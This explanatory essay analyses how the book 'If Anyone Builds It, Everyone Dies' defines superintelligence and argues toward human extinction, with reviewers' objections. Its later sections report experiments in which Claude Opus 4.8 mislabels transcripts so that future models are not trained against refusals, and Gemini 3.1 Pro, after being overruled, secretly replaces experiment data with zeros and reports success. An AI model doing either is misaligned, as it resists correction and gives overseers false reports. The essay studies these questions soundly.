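# How "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" defines superintelligence

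## The book's definition and its exact wording

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they argue would kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it with present methods. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*; the British edition's subtitle is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. A few terms recur in their argument. An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Alignment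 is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity, want it to have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with a wide range of human-level abilities.

The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is on page 4, in the introduction, and the essay *Book Review* reproduces the passage. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their concern is machine intelligence "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". They say such an AI would be better than people at generalizing from experience, solving scientific problems, inventing technologies, planning and plotting, and examining and improving itself. "We might call AI like that" artificial superintelligence, they then write, "once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task".

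### Two standards in one passage

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses two standards for superintelligence: an individual standard, under which an AI must outdo every individual human, and a collective standard, under which it must be smarter than all of humanity together. The authors' statement of their concern includes both, separated by a comma, but the clause that introduces the term "superintelligence" includes only the individual standard.

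If a(t) is how well the AI does at mental task t, and h(t) is how well a particular person does, the individual standard requires a(t) > h(t) for every person and almost every t. The AI must therefore beat the best person at almost every task, such as the world champion at chess, the leading topologist at topology, and the shrewdest negotiator at negotiation. This is already far beyond any human, since nobody leads the world at more than a few things.

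The collective standard replaces h(t) with H(t), the result people get when they pool their work, with division of labor, institutions, instruments and as many years as the job takes. For mental arithmetic, H(t) is hardly better than the best individual's result. Humanity can design an airliner, but one person working alone would get almost nowhere. An AI that could do a third of the design by itself would exceed every individual human at the task and still fall far short of humanity.

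Being better than every individual human is a weaker condition than being better than humanity, as an example from the book's online supplement shows. The supplement answers common questions chapter by chapter and adds background (*Resources for Introduction*). In one of its essays, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the stock market predicts short-term share prices "far better than any individual human can". Since a market consists largely of people trading against one another, a human collective already outperforms every individual in that domain, and organized humanity does so in many others. Markets do not count as ASI, because the definition covers only AI.

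The gap between the individual and collective standards may be smaller for software than for people. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and policy outlet Lawfare, lists advantages the book gives an ASI, including that it could copy itself in minutes and, in principle, think thousands of times faster than a human. A system that met the individual standard could therefore become a workforce. Whether that workforce met the collective standard would depend on its hardware and on how well the copies divided their labor, neither of which follows from the definition.

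The wording leaves some doubt about which standard is the definition. "AI like that" refers to the AI of the preceding sentences, which is smarter than humanity collectively, so a reader could take the collective standard as part of the meaning and the "once" clause as a further condition. Kraus reads the passage in roughly this way. The review describes ASI as the stage at which AI would be smarter than humanity collectively, then uses "thus" to present exceeding every human as a consequence. On the other reading, "like that" only indicates the general kind of AI, and the "once" clause sets the point at which the name applies.

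The second reading has better support, because the authors use the individual standard again when they redefine the term later in the book. *Book Review* quotes them as defining a superintelligence as "a mind much more capable than any human", which does not mention humanity as a whole. The collective standard appears where they describe the danger that worries them, and a reader who carries it over into the definition sets a higher threshold than the authors do.

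The authors' use of "human-level" complicates their definition of superintelligence, because they identify human-level intelligence by what the species has achieved but define superintelligence by comparison with individual humans. The supplement's answer to *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?* ties the term to whatever quality lets humans, unlike chimpanzees, build and maintain a technological civilization. Each person presumably has this quality, but no person has ever built a civilization alone.

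### "Almost", "mental" and the missing margin

The definition covers "every human" without exception but only "almost every mental task", and the introduction doesn't indicate which tasks an ASI could fail. Some failures would be harmless. An AI that was worse than a sommelier at describing wine would still count as superintelligent. But an AI that beat everyone at everything except sticking to a plan for more than a week would also satisfy "almost every", and it would be much less alarming. This matters in practice because MIRI itself expects uneven abilities. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, describes weak AIs as having "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills".

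"Almost every" is also a proportion, so applying it requires a way to count mental tasks, and mathematics could count as one task or ten thousand. In the supplement's answer to *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, the authors say that one mind is more general than another if it copes with a wider range of environments and challenges. They concede that they can't quantify environments and challenges, so they have no formal definition of generality, and they add that they find this unsatisfying too. The definition of ASI therefore clearly excludes a calculator and would clearly include a machine that beat everyone at everything, but nobody can compute where the line falls between them.

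"Mental" excludes sprinting and weightlifting, but its other limits are less clear. In a passage on generality, the authors remark that an octopus's brain may be better than a human's at controlling eight arms. Controlling arms is work for a brain, though few people would call it a mental task, and the same doubt applies to driving a car or performing surgery. The authors give some guidance in the supplement, where they warn readers not to take "artificial intelligence" to mean artificial book smarts or artificial consciousness. They ask readers to think of prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that bring about an outcome). This makes "mental" broad enough to include manipulation, persuasion and physical control as well as exams, and it does not require the machine to have an inner life.

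The earlier definition uses "exceeds" without specifying how much better the AI has to be. Read literally, it would count an AI slightly better than the best human at almost everything as a superintelligence. The later definition fixes this by requiring the AI to be "much more capable". It also partly clarifies "almost" by excluding problems without "room to substantially improve over human performance", such as noughts and crosses, which an attentive adult already plays perfectly. But it still includes the word "almost" alongside this exemption, so some unspecified exceptions remain.

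The introduction may not specify a margin partly because the authors do not expect AI to stay near the threshold for long. MIRI cites Go, where in about a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI in general moved like that, a system that had just crossed the threshold would soon be far past it, and the missing adverb would matter only briefly. But that is a forecast, and the definition itself is still imprecise. The introduction's "We might call" suggests that the authors knew they were offering a first gloss. The later passage uses "We will describe it", so it is more likely to be the book's considered definition, although reviewers tend to quote the one on page 4.

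### Why the authors avoid "AGI"

Kraus reports that the authors left out the more popular term, AGI, because of "how much people disagree about what it means". Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* collects definitions that clearly describe different things. One from Google DeepMind requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Another, by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, requires a program that controls itself autonomously and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A system could meet DeepMind's definition without having worries or feelings. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a survey by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, finds that such definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, remarks on how little consensus there is about a goal that all the leading laboratories have informally adopted.

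In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, the edited collection that Goertzel says made the phrase widely known. Goertzel's title also uses "AGI", the term the book's authors took out, which shows that other writers need not follow their choice of words.

The term "superintelligence" only partly avoids the problem. *Book Review* distinguishes the real thing from the "hype thing" that Meta hopes will sell advertising on smart glasses. Writers who use the word seriously also set different thresholds for it. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the most demanding level of AGI already matches the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts, and superintelligence is anything beyond that. An AI that outdid each expert individually but not the experts together would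 be a superintelligence under the book's clause, but would not even be a full AGI under this scheme.

### Earlier definitions

The book's definition has precedents going back decades. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the 1997 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *The Problem*, MIRI defines ASI as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones.

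| Text | Compared with | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | far | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1997 | the best human brains | much | practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | greatly | virtually all domains of interest |
| MIRI, 2024 | humans | substantially | all capacities |
| The book, introduction | every human | no margin | almost every mental task |
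| The book, later definition | any human | much | almost every prediction and steering problem with room for improvement |

Of the six definitions in the table, only the introduction's has no word indicating how far a superintelligence must surpass humans, which makes it the weakest in that respect. The other definitions from the authors' own institute all include such a word.

Like the book, Good and the Bostrom of 1997 compare the machine with the best individual human. Bostrom also wrote in 1997 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. The unqualified "humans" in Bostrom's 2014 wording and in *The Problem* could mean typical people, the best people or everybody at once. Bostrom is more specific elsewhere in his 2014 book, where he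 describes minds that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains". The generality matters as much as the level of ability. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that calculators are already superintelligent in a narrow sense, so Bostrom must have general AI in mind.

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities can design better machines than people can, and those can design better ones still. This argument is the origin of the phrase "intelligence explosion". If "almost every" replaces "all", the first step no longer follows, because machine design might be one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by naming self-improvement in their list of abilities just before the formal clause, but the problem remains for anyone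 who quotes the clause without the list.

MIRI's "all capacities" is broader than anything in the book, and it shifts the subject somewhat from intelligence to power. Military capacity, for example, depends on factories and fuel as well as on thought. An AI could exceed every general at strategy, a mental task, and still have no army. The book's wording separates intelligence from the power it might obtain, so its authors have to argue that one leads to the other.

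### How reviewers restate it

Paraphrases of the definition often change it, usually by raising the bar. Kraus describes the systems the authors fear as ones that would reason and plan "far more effectively than any human who has ever lived", with ASI as an advanced stage they might later reach. "Far" adds a margin that the introduction doesn't specify, and "who has ever lived" extends the comparison to dead people such as John von Neumann. Both changes fit the spirit of the book, but together they make the threshold for ASI look considerably higher than the wording on page 4 does.

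SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines ASI as machine intelligence "surpassing humanity at nearly every mental task". It swaps in synonyms and also replaces the book's "every human" with "humanity". Read literally, the second change turns the book's individual standard into a collective one. A machine that outdid every aircraft engineer would meet the book's condition for that task, but under the study guide's definition it would also have to outdo the whole aircraft industry.

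Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a response to an interview Yudkowsky gave about the book, describes superintelligence as AI so much smarter than humans "that we cannot hope to contain or control them". This is a larger change than the other two because it makes loss of control part of the definition. A system that people controlled would then not count as a superintelligence, so nobody could disagree with the authors about whether people can control one. The book defines superintelligence by ability alone and argues separately that people would lose control of it.

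## Intelligence as prediction and steering

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering, whatever parts perform it. They compare this to the definition of an engine. Rocket engines, combustion engines and hamster wheels have almost nothing in common inside, but each is an engine because it turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish counts as intelligent within chess because it steers games toward checkmate, though its insides don't resemble a brain.

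Under this definition, a computer can be intelligent without neurons, just as a rocket can have an engine without pistons. But the definition doesn't cover how to build an intelligence or what happens inside one.

### Scoring predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that there is roughly one good way to grade predictions and no comparable way to grade where a mind is steering. They argue for the first claim by imagining developers who want to train a program to predict the color of the sky. The crudest method lets the program assign a number to each color and rewards it in proportion to the number it gave the correct one. The program would soon assign huge numbers to every color, so the developers require the numbers to add up to 100 percent, as probabilities do.

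That requirement doesn't make the program honest. Suppose the sky is blue 80 percent of the time, and the program gives probability q to blue and 1 − q to not blue. If the reward equals the probability given to the truth, the average reward is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which keeps rising until q reaches 1. Claiming certainty earns 0.80 on average, while the honest forecast of 80/20 earns 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, which omits the 0.04 earned on days when the sky isn't blue. The slip doesn't change the result.) A program trained this way would always be certain, and wrong one day in five.

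Scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome fixes this. The average score becomes 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is 0 and all others are negative.

| Forecast (blue / not blue) | Average reward = probability | Average reward = logarithm |
|---|---|---|
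| 80 / 20 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.80 | unbounded loss |

Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists others, including the Brier score, which penalizes squared error. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that alternatives exist but prefer logarithms because the total score is the same whether a forecaster treats the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. The probability of "blue and dry" is the probability of blue times the probability of dry given blue, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

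The score under the logarithmic rule also depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery report José Bernardo's 1979 proof that, under certain conditions, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property. They add that the property's appeal is debatable, since some atmospheric scientists want forecasters to get credit for near misses.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten, and one forecaster gives rain a 99.9 percent chance every day while another gives it 60 percent. The overconfident forecaster does better on total squared error, with about 1.0 against the cautious one's 1.8. But the overconfident forecaster does worse on the logarithmic rule, scoring −6.9 against −5.5, because that rule heavily penalizes giving the single dry day a 0.1 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares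 are right that there is an objective best forecast, but the ranking of imperfect forecasters depends partly on the rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about convergence depends only on which forecast is best. Under any strictly proper rule, each departure from the true odds worsens the expected score (by 0.43 on the logarithmic rule for the 99/1 forecast above). Forecasters who have the same information and keep improving must therefore move toward the same numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a program that predicts the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever technology the developers use, a program that gets good at this will expect blue, gray or dark, and never plaid. If it keeps making some mistake, more data and computing power may well fix it. But two excellent forecasters can disagree indefinitely if one has information the other lacks.

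### Steering and the utility theorem

Steering has no such common target. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. If someone orders a pizza and ends up with pineapple on it, nobody can judge how well they steered without knowing whether they like pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that much of the skill is common to all destinations, since an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. They call the destination itself a free parameter. More computing power tends to correct a wrong prediction, but it makes a system with the wrong destination more likely to reach it.

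Yudkowsky described steering years earlier under the name "optimization process". In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he considers a friend driving through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that the friend will arrive, even though he can't predict the turns, because he knows where the friend wants to go.

For formal support, the authors cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

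- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

If all four axioms hold, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The axioms do not determine which outcomes get the high numbers.

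Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the theorem more broadly as the claim that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. "Inefficient" here means roughly that it wastes resources or passes up free gains. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it started. Their own example is Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour. If the fox then refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, it has either wasted energy on the jump or passed up cheap grapes.

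This overstates what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. Their theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, like the odds on a roulette wheel, so it can't show that an agent has probabilistic beliefs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem comes closer. It starts from preferences among acts whose results depend on uncertain events and, with stronger axioms, derives both the probabilities and the utilities. The passage does mention "other results of its kind", which would include Savage's theorem, the one its argument needs.

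Even Savage's theorem describes an agent's choices, not its machinery. An agent that chooses as if it had certain beliefs and desires need not contain anything corresponding to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge other readings but favor treating the derived beliefs and desires as the real causes of the preferences, on the grounds that this is the best explanation. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems cannot provide the foundations of decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that an effective mind both predicts and steers "in some sense", perhaps unconsciously, and they warn readers not to expect a real AI to have separate modules for the two.

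A utility function can also be trivial, since any behavior maximizes a function that gives 1 to exactly that behavior and 0 to everything else. The authors guard against this by asking for a simple function that doesn't change over time, and this restriction makes the fox inefficient. But a simple function could still reward almost anything, including answering the current question well and then stopping. The theorems support the claim that steering has a free parameter, but they give no reason to expect an AI's destination to be ambitious or to concern the world at large.

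### Generality without a measure

Stockfish steers very well but threatens no one, so the argument in If Anyone Builds It also requires breadth. The book has no formal measure of breadth, so it compares machines. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't even play checkers. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, led to a variant that broke previous records at chess, and the book's supplement adds that the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. Neither machine could fetch milk from a shop, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that some methods of intelligence are much more general than others.

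The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had mastered Go could not play chess. This fits the book's advice to judge generality by how much a mind can learn, not how much it already knows. The book compares two people who have moved to a new town. One memorizes the routes to the office and the shops, while the other studies a map and can then find a way anywhere or avoid rush-hour traffic.

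In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formally defined something even broader, "universal intelligence", as an agent's ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) rejects it as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly over so vast a range. The paper also denies that human intelligence is general. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the example, because they say that human intelligence isn't universal and that people can't match the best chess programs. They claim that people can learn far more kinds of things than Deep Blue could, which Carlsen's losses to computers don't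 contradict.

Goldfeder and colleagues' stronger objection is that a definition nobody can measure "is not really much of a definition at all". If so, Yudkowsky and Soares are forecasting the arrival of something they can't define. Their answer, in If Anyone Builds It's *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, is that intelligence is a natural phenomenon like any other and its science is young. That is fair up to a point, since people could tell hot from cold before they had thermometers. A rough ordering is enough to make sense of the claim that machines could become more general than people, but it is much less useful for judging how close they are to doing so.

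The book's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* also offers a way to compare two minds without a scale. It calls Alice "epistemically efficient" relative to Bob, within some domain, if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which her predictions are mistaken. She is "instrumentally efficient" relative to him if he can't predict any of the ways in which her steering fails. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most chess players, but not relative to Stockfish. When one of his moves looks bad to most players, they should doubt their own analysis. An efficient mind can still be wrong. Advanced aliens would misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could say whether their guess was too high or too low. Efficiency requires a large gap in skill, because a slightly better chess player still makes blunders that the opponent can spot. It therefore helps specify, one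 domain at a time, what "much more capable" means in the book's later definition.

### Chilson's objection

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for the magazine Reason, Neil Chilson (2026) objects to including steering in the definition. Chilson argues that understanding and acting are distinct capacities, and that a definition that merges them makes every sufficiently intelligent system a "world-shaping agent" before anyone has produced evidence. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't drive the car or clear the traffic.

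Neither example cleanly separates prediction from steering. The economist lacks power over markets but still plans research and chooses methods. Google Maps also steers, in the book's sense, when it picks the turns that will get a driver to work soonest, though only within a narrow domain and toward a destination the driver chose. The examples do show that a system can steer well without having a destination of its own or any control over the world.

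Chilson's Reason review also claims that large language models are "prediction without steering", and that when companies build agents from them, the parts that set goals, plan and execute are "crafted, not grown". This was roughly true of some early agents, in which programmers wrote the sequence of steps and used a model to fill in each one, but it is wrong about the agents of 2026. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, scoring it with logarithms. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often over many steps and with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a well-documented early example. Its developers rewarded correct final answers, and the model learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed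 it to.

Engineers write the surrounding software, which passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and enforces permissions. The user or the developer usually supplies the goal in ordinary language. But the planning, which is the central part of steering, comes mostly from the trained weights. The training also illustrates the book's contrast between prediction and steering, because developers can score predictions of any text with one rule, but to train steering they have to decide what counts as success in each kind of task.

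Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reply to anyone who wants prediction alone. They argue that very good prediction requires planning. Predicting the physical world may require new theories, which in turn require experiments. A researcher who finds halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a form of steering. Chilson answers that this shows only that systems that can't act will predict some things less well. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

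Chilson is right about the weather, but the reply is meant to show that whoever builds a superhuman predictor will probably also have built a capable planner. That argument doesn't depend on controlling the thing predicted. It is plausible for scientific discovery but much less so for forecasting tomorrow's rain, where a program can do well using data that other people collected. The reply also doesn't show that the planning would extend beyond the question at hand.

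Chilson's remaining counterexample is markets. They predict scarcity through prices and steer resources accordingly, nobody designed or fully understands them, and they have produced prosperity and no catastrophe. The definition doesn't imply that everything that predicts and steers is deadly, so markets don't refute it. The book also counts Stockfish, which is harmless, as a system that steers. Moreover, markets run on what people are willing to pay for, so human wants largely determine where they steer. Where an AI steers need not depend on human wants in this way, and alignment concerns whether it would.

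The charge of circularity is therefore partly right. The definition guarantees that a superintelligence can steer, so an AI that answered every factual question but couldn't plan would not count as one. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to argue separately that the AI would have lasting goals of its own, that those goals would conflict with human ones, and that it would have the means to pursue them. They begin with the claim that training produces goals. Removing steering from the definition would not remove the danger they describe, because companies are already training AI systems to plan and act.

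## The argument from superintelligence to human extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares attach two conditions to their thesis that the book's title leaves out. The thesis, as Kraus quotes it, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an ASI "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They do not claim that every superintelligence would be deadly, since the thesis would not cover one built after decades of progress in understanding artificial minds. The word "remotely" does extend the thesis to improved versions of today's training methods.

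The argument has seven steps. Some hold only if the AI beats every individual human (the individual standard), some only if it is smarter than humanity as a whole (the collective standard), and some would hold for much weaker systems.

| Step | Standard it needs | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| ASI is possible, and companies are pursuing it | Individual | Theory and observation |
| AI models are "grown, not crafted" | Neither | Observation |
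| Training for success produces wants | Neither | Theory and analogy |
| Those wants will not be human ones | Neither | Analogy, with some observation |
| Fulfilling them leaves no place for people | Collective, in part | Theory |
| ASI would win a conflict with humanity | Collective | Analogy and scenario |
| Humanity gets one try | Collective | Theory and analogy |

*Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls this a conjunctive argument, meaning that every step must hold for the argument to support its conclusion.

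### Building ASI

The case that someone could build ASI starts from physics, since no known law keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the human level. As for whether anyone will try, MIRI says the leading companies' stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI able to automate AI research could quickly take the industry further.

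The thesis could hold even if this step fails, because it concerns only what happens if someone builds ASI. Kelsey Piper takes roughly that position in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Piper accepts the claim in the book's title but doubts that anyone will build ASI, expecting current projects to produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general.

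The claim that AI models are "grown, not crafted" is already true of chatbots. Engineers choose a network's structure and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the network's numerical weights. Nobody can read 500 billion of them and tell what behavior they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behavior.

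In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier doubts that the conclusion depends on AI being trained rather than written by hand. In 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, he already expected it to have alien values. If both kinds of AI lead to the same result, Collier argues, the difference between them is poor evidence for it. Max Harms of MIRI replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the old argument was never only about handwritten code. He says that nobody knew then, or knows now, how to write down the right values or write a process that would arrive at them.

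That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that opacity is only one of several obstacles. Better tools for reading weights wouldn't satisfy the authors, who argue that people can find a flaw in an AI without knowing how to fix it.

### Whether training produces wants

The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as "wanting" to win. In their sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it when obstacles appear, whether or not it has feelings.

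*The Road to Wanting*, an essay in the book's online supplement, arranges examples on a scale. A rock rolling downhill wants nothing, because it does nothing to avoid getting stuck. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved a digger wasp's cricket forty times while she was inside checking her burrow, and each time she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. A wasp from another colony of the same species learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in. The essay guesses that beavers probably go further and treat a leak in a dam as something to stop by whatever means work.

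Evolution kept producing flexible animals because they could overcome more obstacles, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favor flexible AI for the same reason. In their example, training a robotaxi to succeed in every city favors a program that can plan routes from a street map over one that has memorized a list of turns.

*Book Review* considers this the weak step in the argument. The reviewer argues that the robotaxi finds a way around a closed road, and a chess program guards its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. Nothing in the example, on this view, gives the program lasting goals that it would protect against modification. The objection that the preferences aren't "genuine" fails, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines wanting by behavior. The objection about lasting goals is much stronger, because Stockfish wants to win by that definition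 but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program mid-game.

Piper's version of this objection is that the book needs, but barely argues for, the premise that nobody can soon build an AI that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly but has no long-term goals beyond that. In Piper's view, most thoughtful critics are imagining a much better ChatGPT, not a hostile machine that people would build and outwit. The book's definition of intelligence doesn't support the premise, because it requires skill at steering but not lasting goals. The strongest support the book offers is commercial demand. Piper agrees that companies want AI employees that can act independently, and an AI has to keep a goal for as long as its task lasts, but this doesn't show that it would have any goals afterward.

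### Evidence of wants in AI models

In 2026 the Changing Lanes reviewer reposted *Book Review* with a reconsideration at the top, citing an Anthropic study that asked models to grade transcripts. According to the reviewer, the models gave favorable grades about 74 percent of the time when unfavorable grades would bring "punishment", but only 3 percent of the time when favorable grades would. The reviewer concluded that the models were steering by anticipated consequences, which is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one".

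Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report the experiment behind those figures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They used 18 transcripts in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI models, and others involved surveillance of citizens. An AI judge had to label whether Sonnet had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". One prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts with that label as negative training examples, to discourage such refusals in future models (the "punishment"). A reversed prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant".

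Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls under the first prompt and 3.3 percent under the reversed one. Some of its written reasoning described the correct label as a way of training future versions of itself not to refuse.

The 74 and 3 percent figures are for Opus 4.8 alone. Under the first prompt, four other Claude models gave the wrong label between 62.2 and 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had picked subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the gap doesn't show that other companies' models lack such leanings. The wording also mattered, since Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 percent of the time when the instructions said that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliance.

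A more mundane explanation is that any mention of consequences makes AI judges lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that three judge models became more lenient when told that their verdicts could lead to a model's retraining or decommissioning. They also tended toward leniency when the stated consequence was deployment, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. Conflict avoidance could explain these findings even if the judges don't care about the outcome. But it can't explain the Opus 4.8 result, because a judge that had just become more lenient would have favored "compliant" under both prompts.

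Lynch and colleagues also ran a longer simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, had objected to an experiment and been overruled. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and then reported success. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such behavior, and in 12 of the runs Gemini remarked that it might be in a test.

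Both experiments are good evidence of wants in the behavioral sense, but motives are harder to establish. *Value leakage*, a study of how models' values color their answers, credits a model with a value if the model states it or the value explains the model's behavior well. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that five models often acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, but couldn't easily tell whether such concern caused the behavior. The book's argument requires only the behavior, but the behavior has to last. A labeling call ends after one reply, and Gemini's sabotage concerned the experiment it was already working on. Neither experiment shows a model carrying a plan of its own from one task to the next.

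### Why the wants would not be human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares support this step mostly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People now crave ice cream and have invented sweeteners that taste sweet but supply almost no energy. Nobody could easily have predicted this from the pressure to survive and reproduce.

The book's online supplement illustrates the point with an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might prefer bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Each preference produces the same red barn in training, but they would lead to very different behavior if the AI became much smarter.

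Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test a model and change course. Writing for their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They consider upbringing a closer parallel to AI training, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

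This considerably weakens the evolutionary analogy. It weakens the barn example less, because developers who directly control the weights still can't tell which preference they have instilled if they can check only the painting.

Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable. The supplement offers six kinds of incident as signs of alien drives, including models that cheat on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior by AI because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues write that by that logic, a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office.

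They are right that the theory explains friendly chatbots too easily. It would still count against the theory if AI systems kept respecting their makers' intentions when they could gain by not doing so and had no reason to suspect a test. Such tests are hard to run because models often recognize them, so the theory remains poorly tested. The mislabeling experiment partly supports each side. Opus 4.8 departed from its instructions, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it did so to protect refusals that many people would admire.

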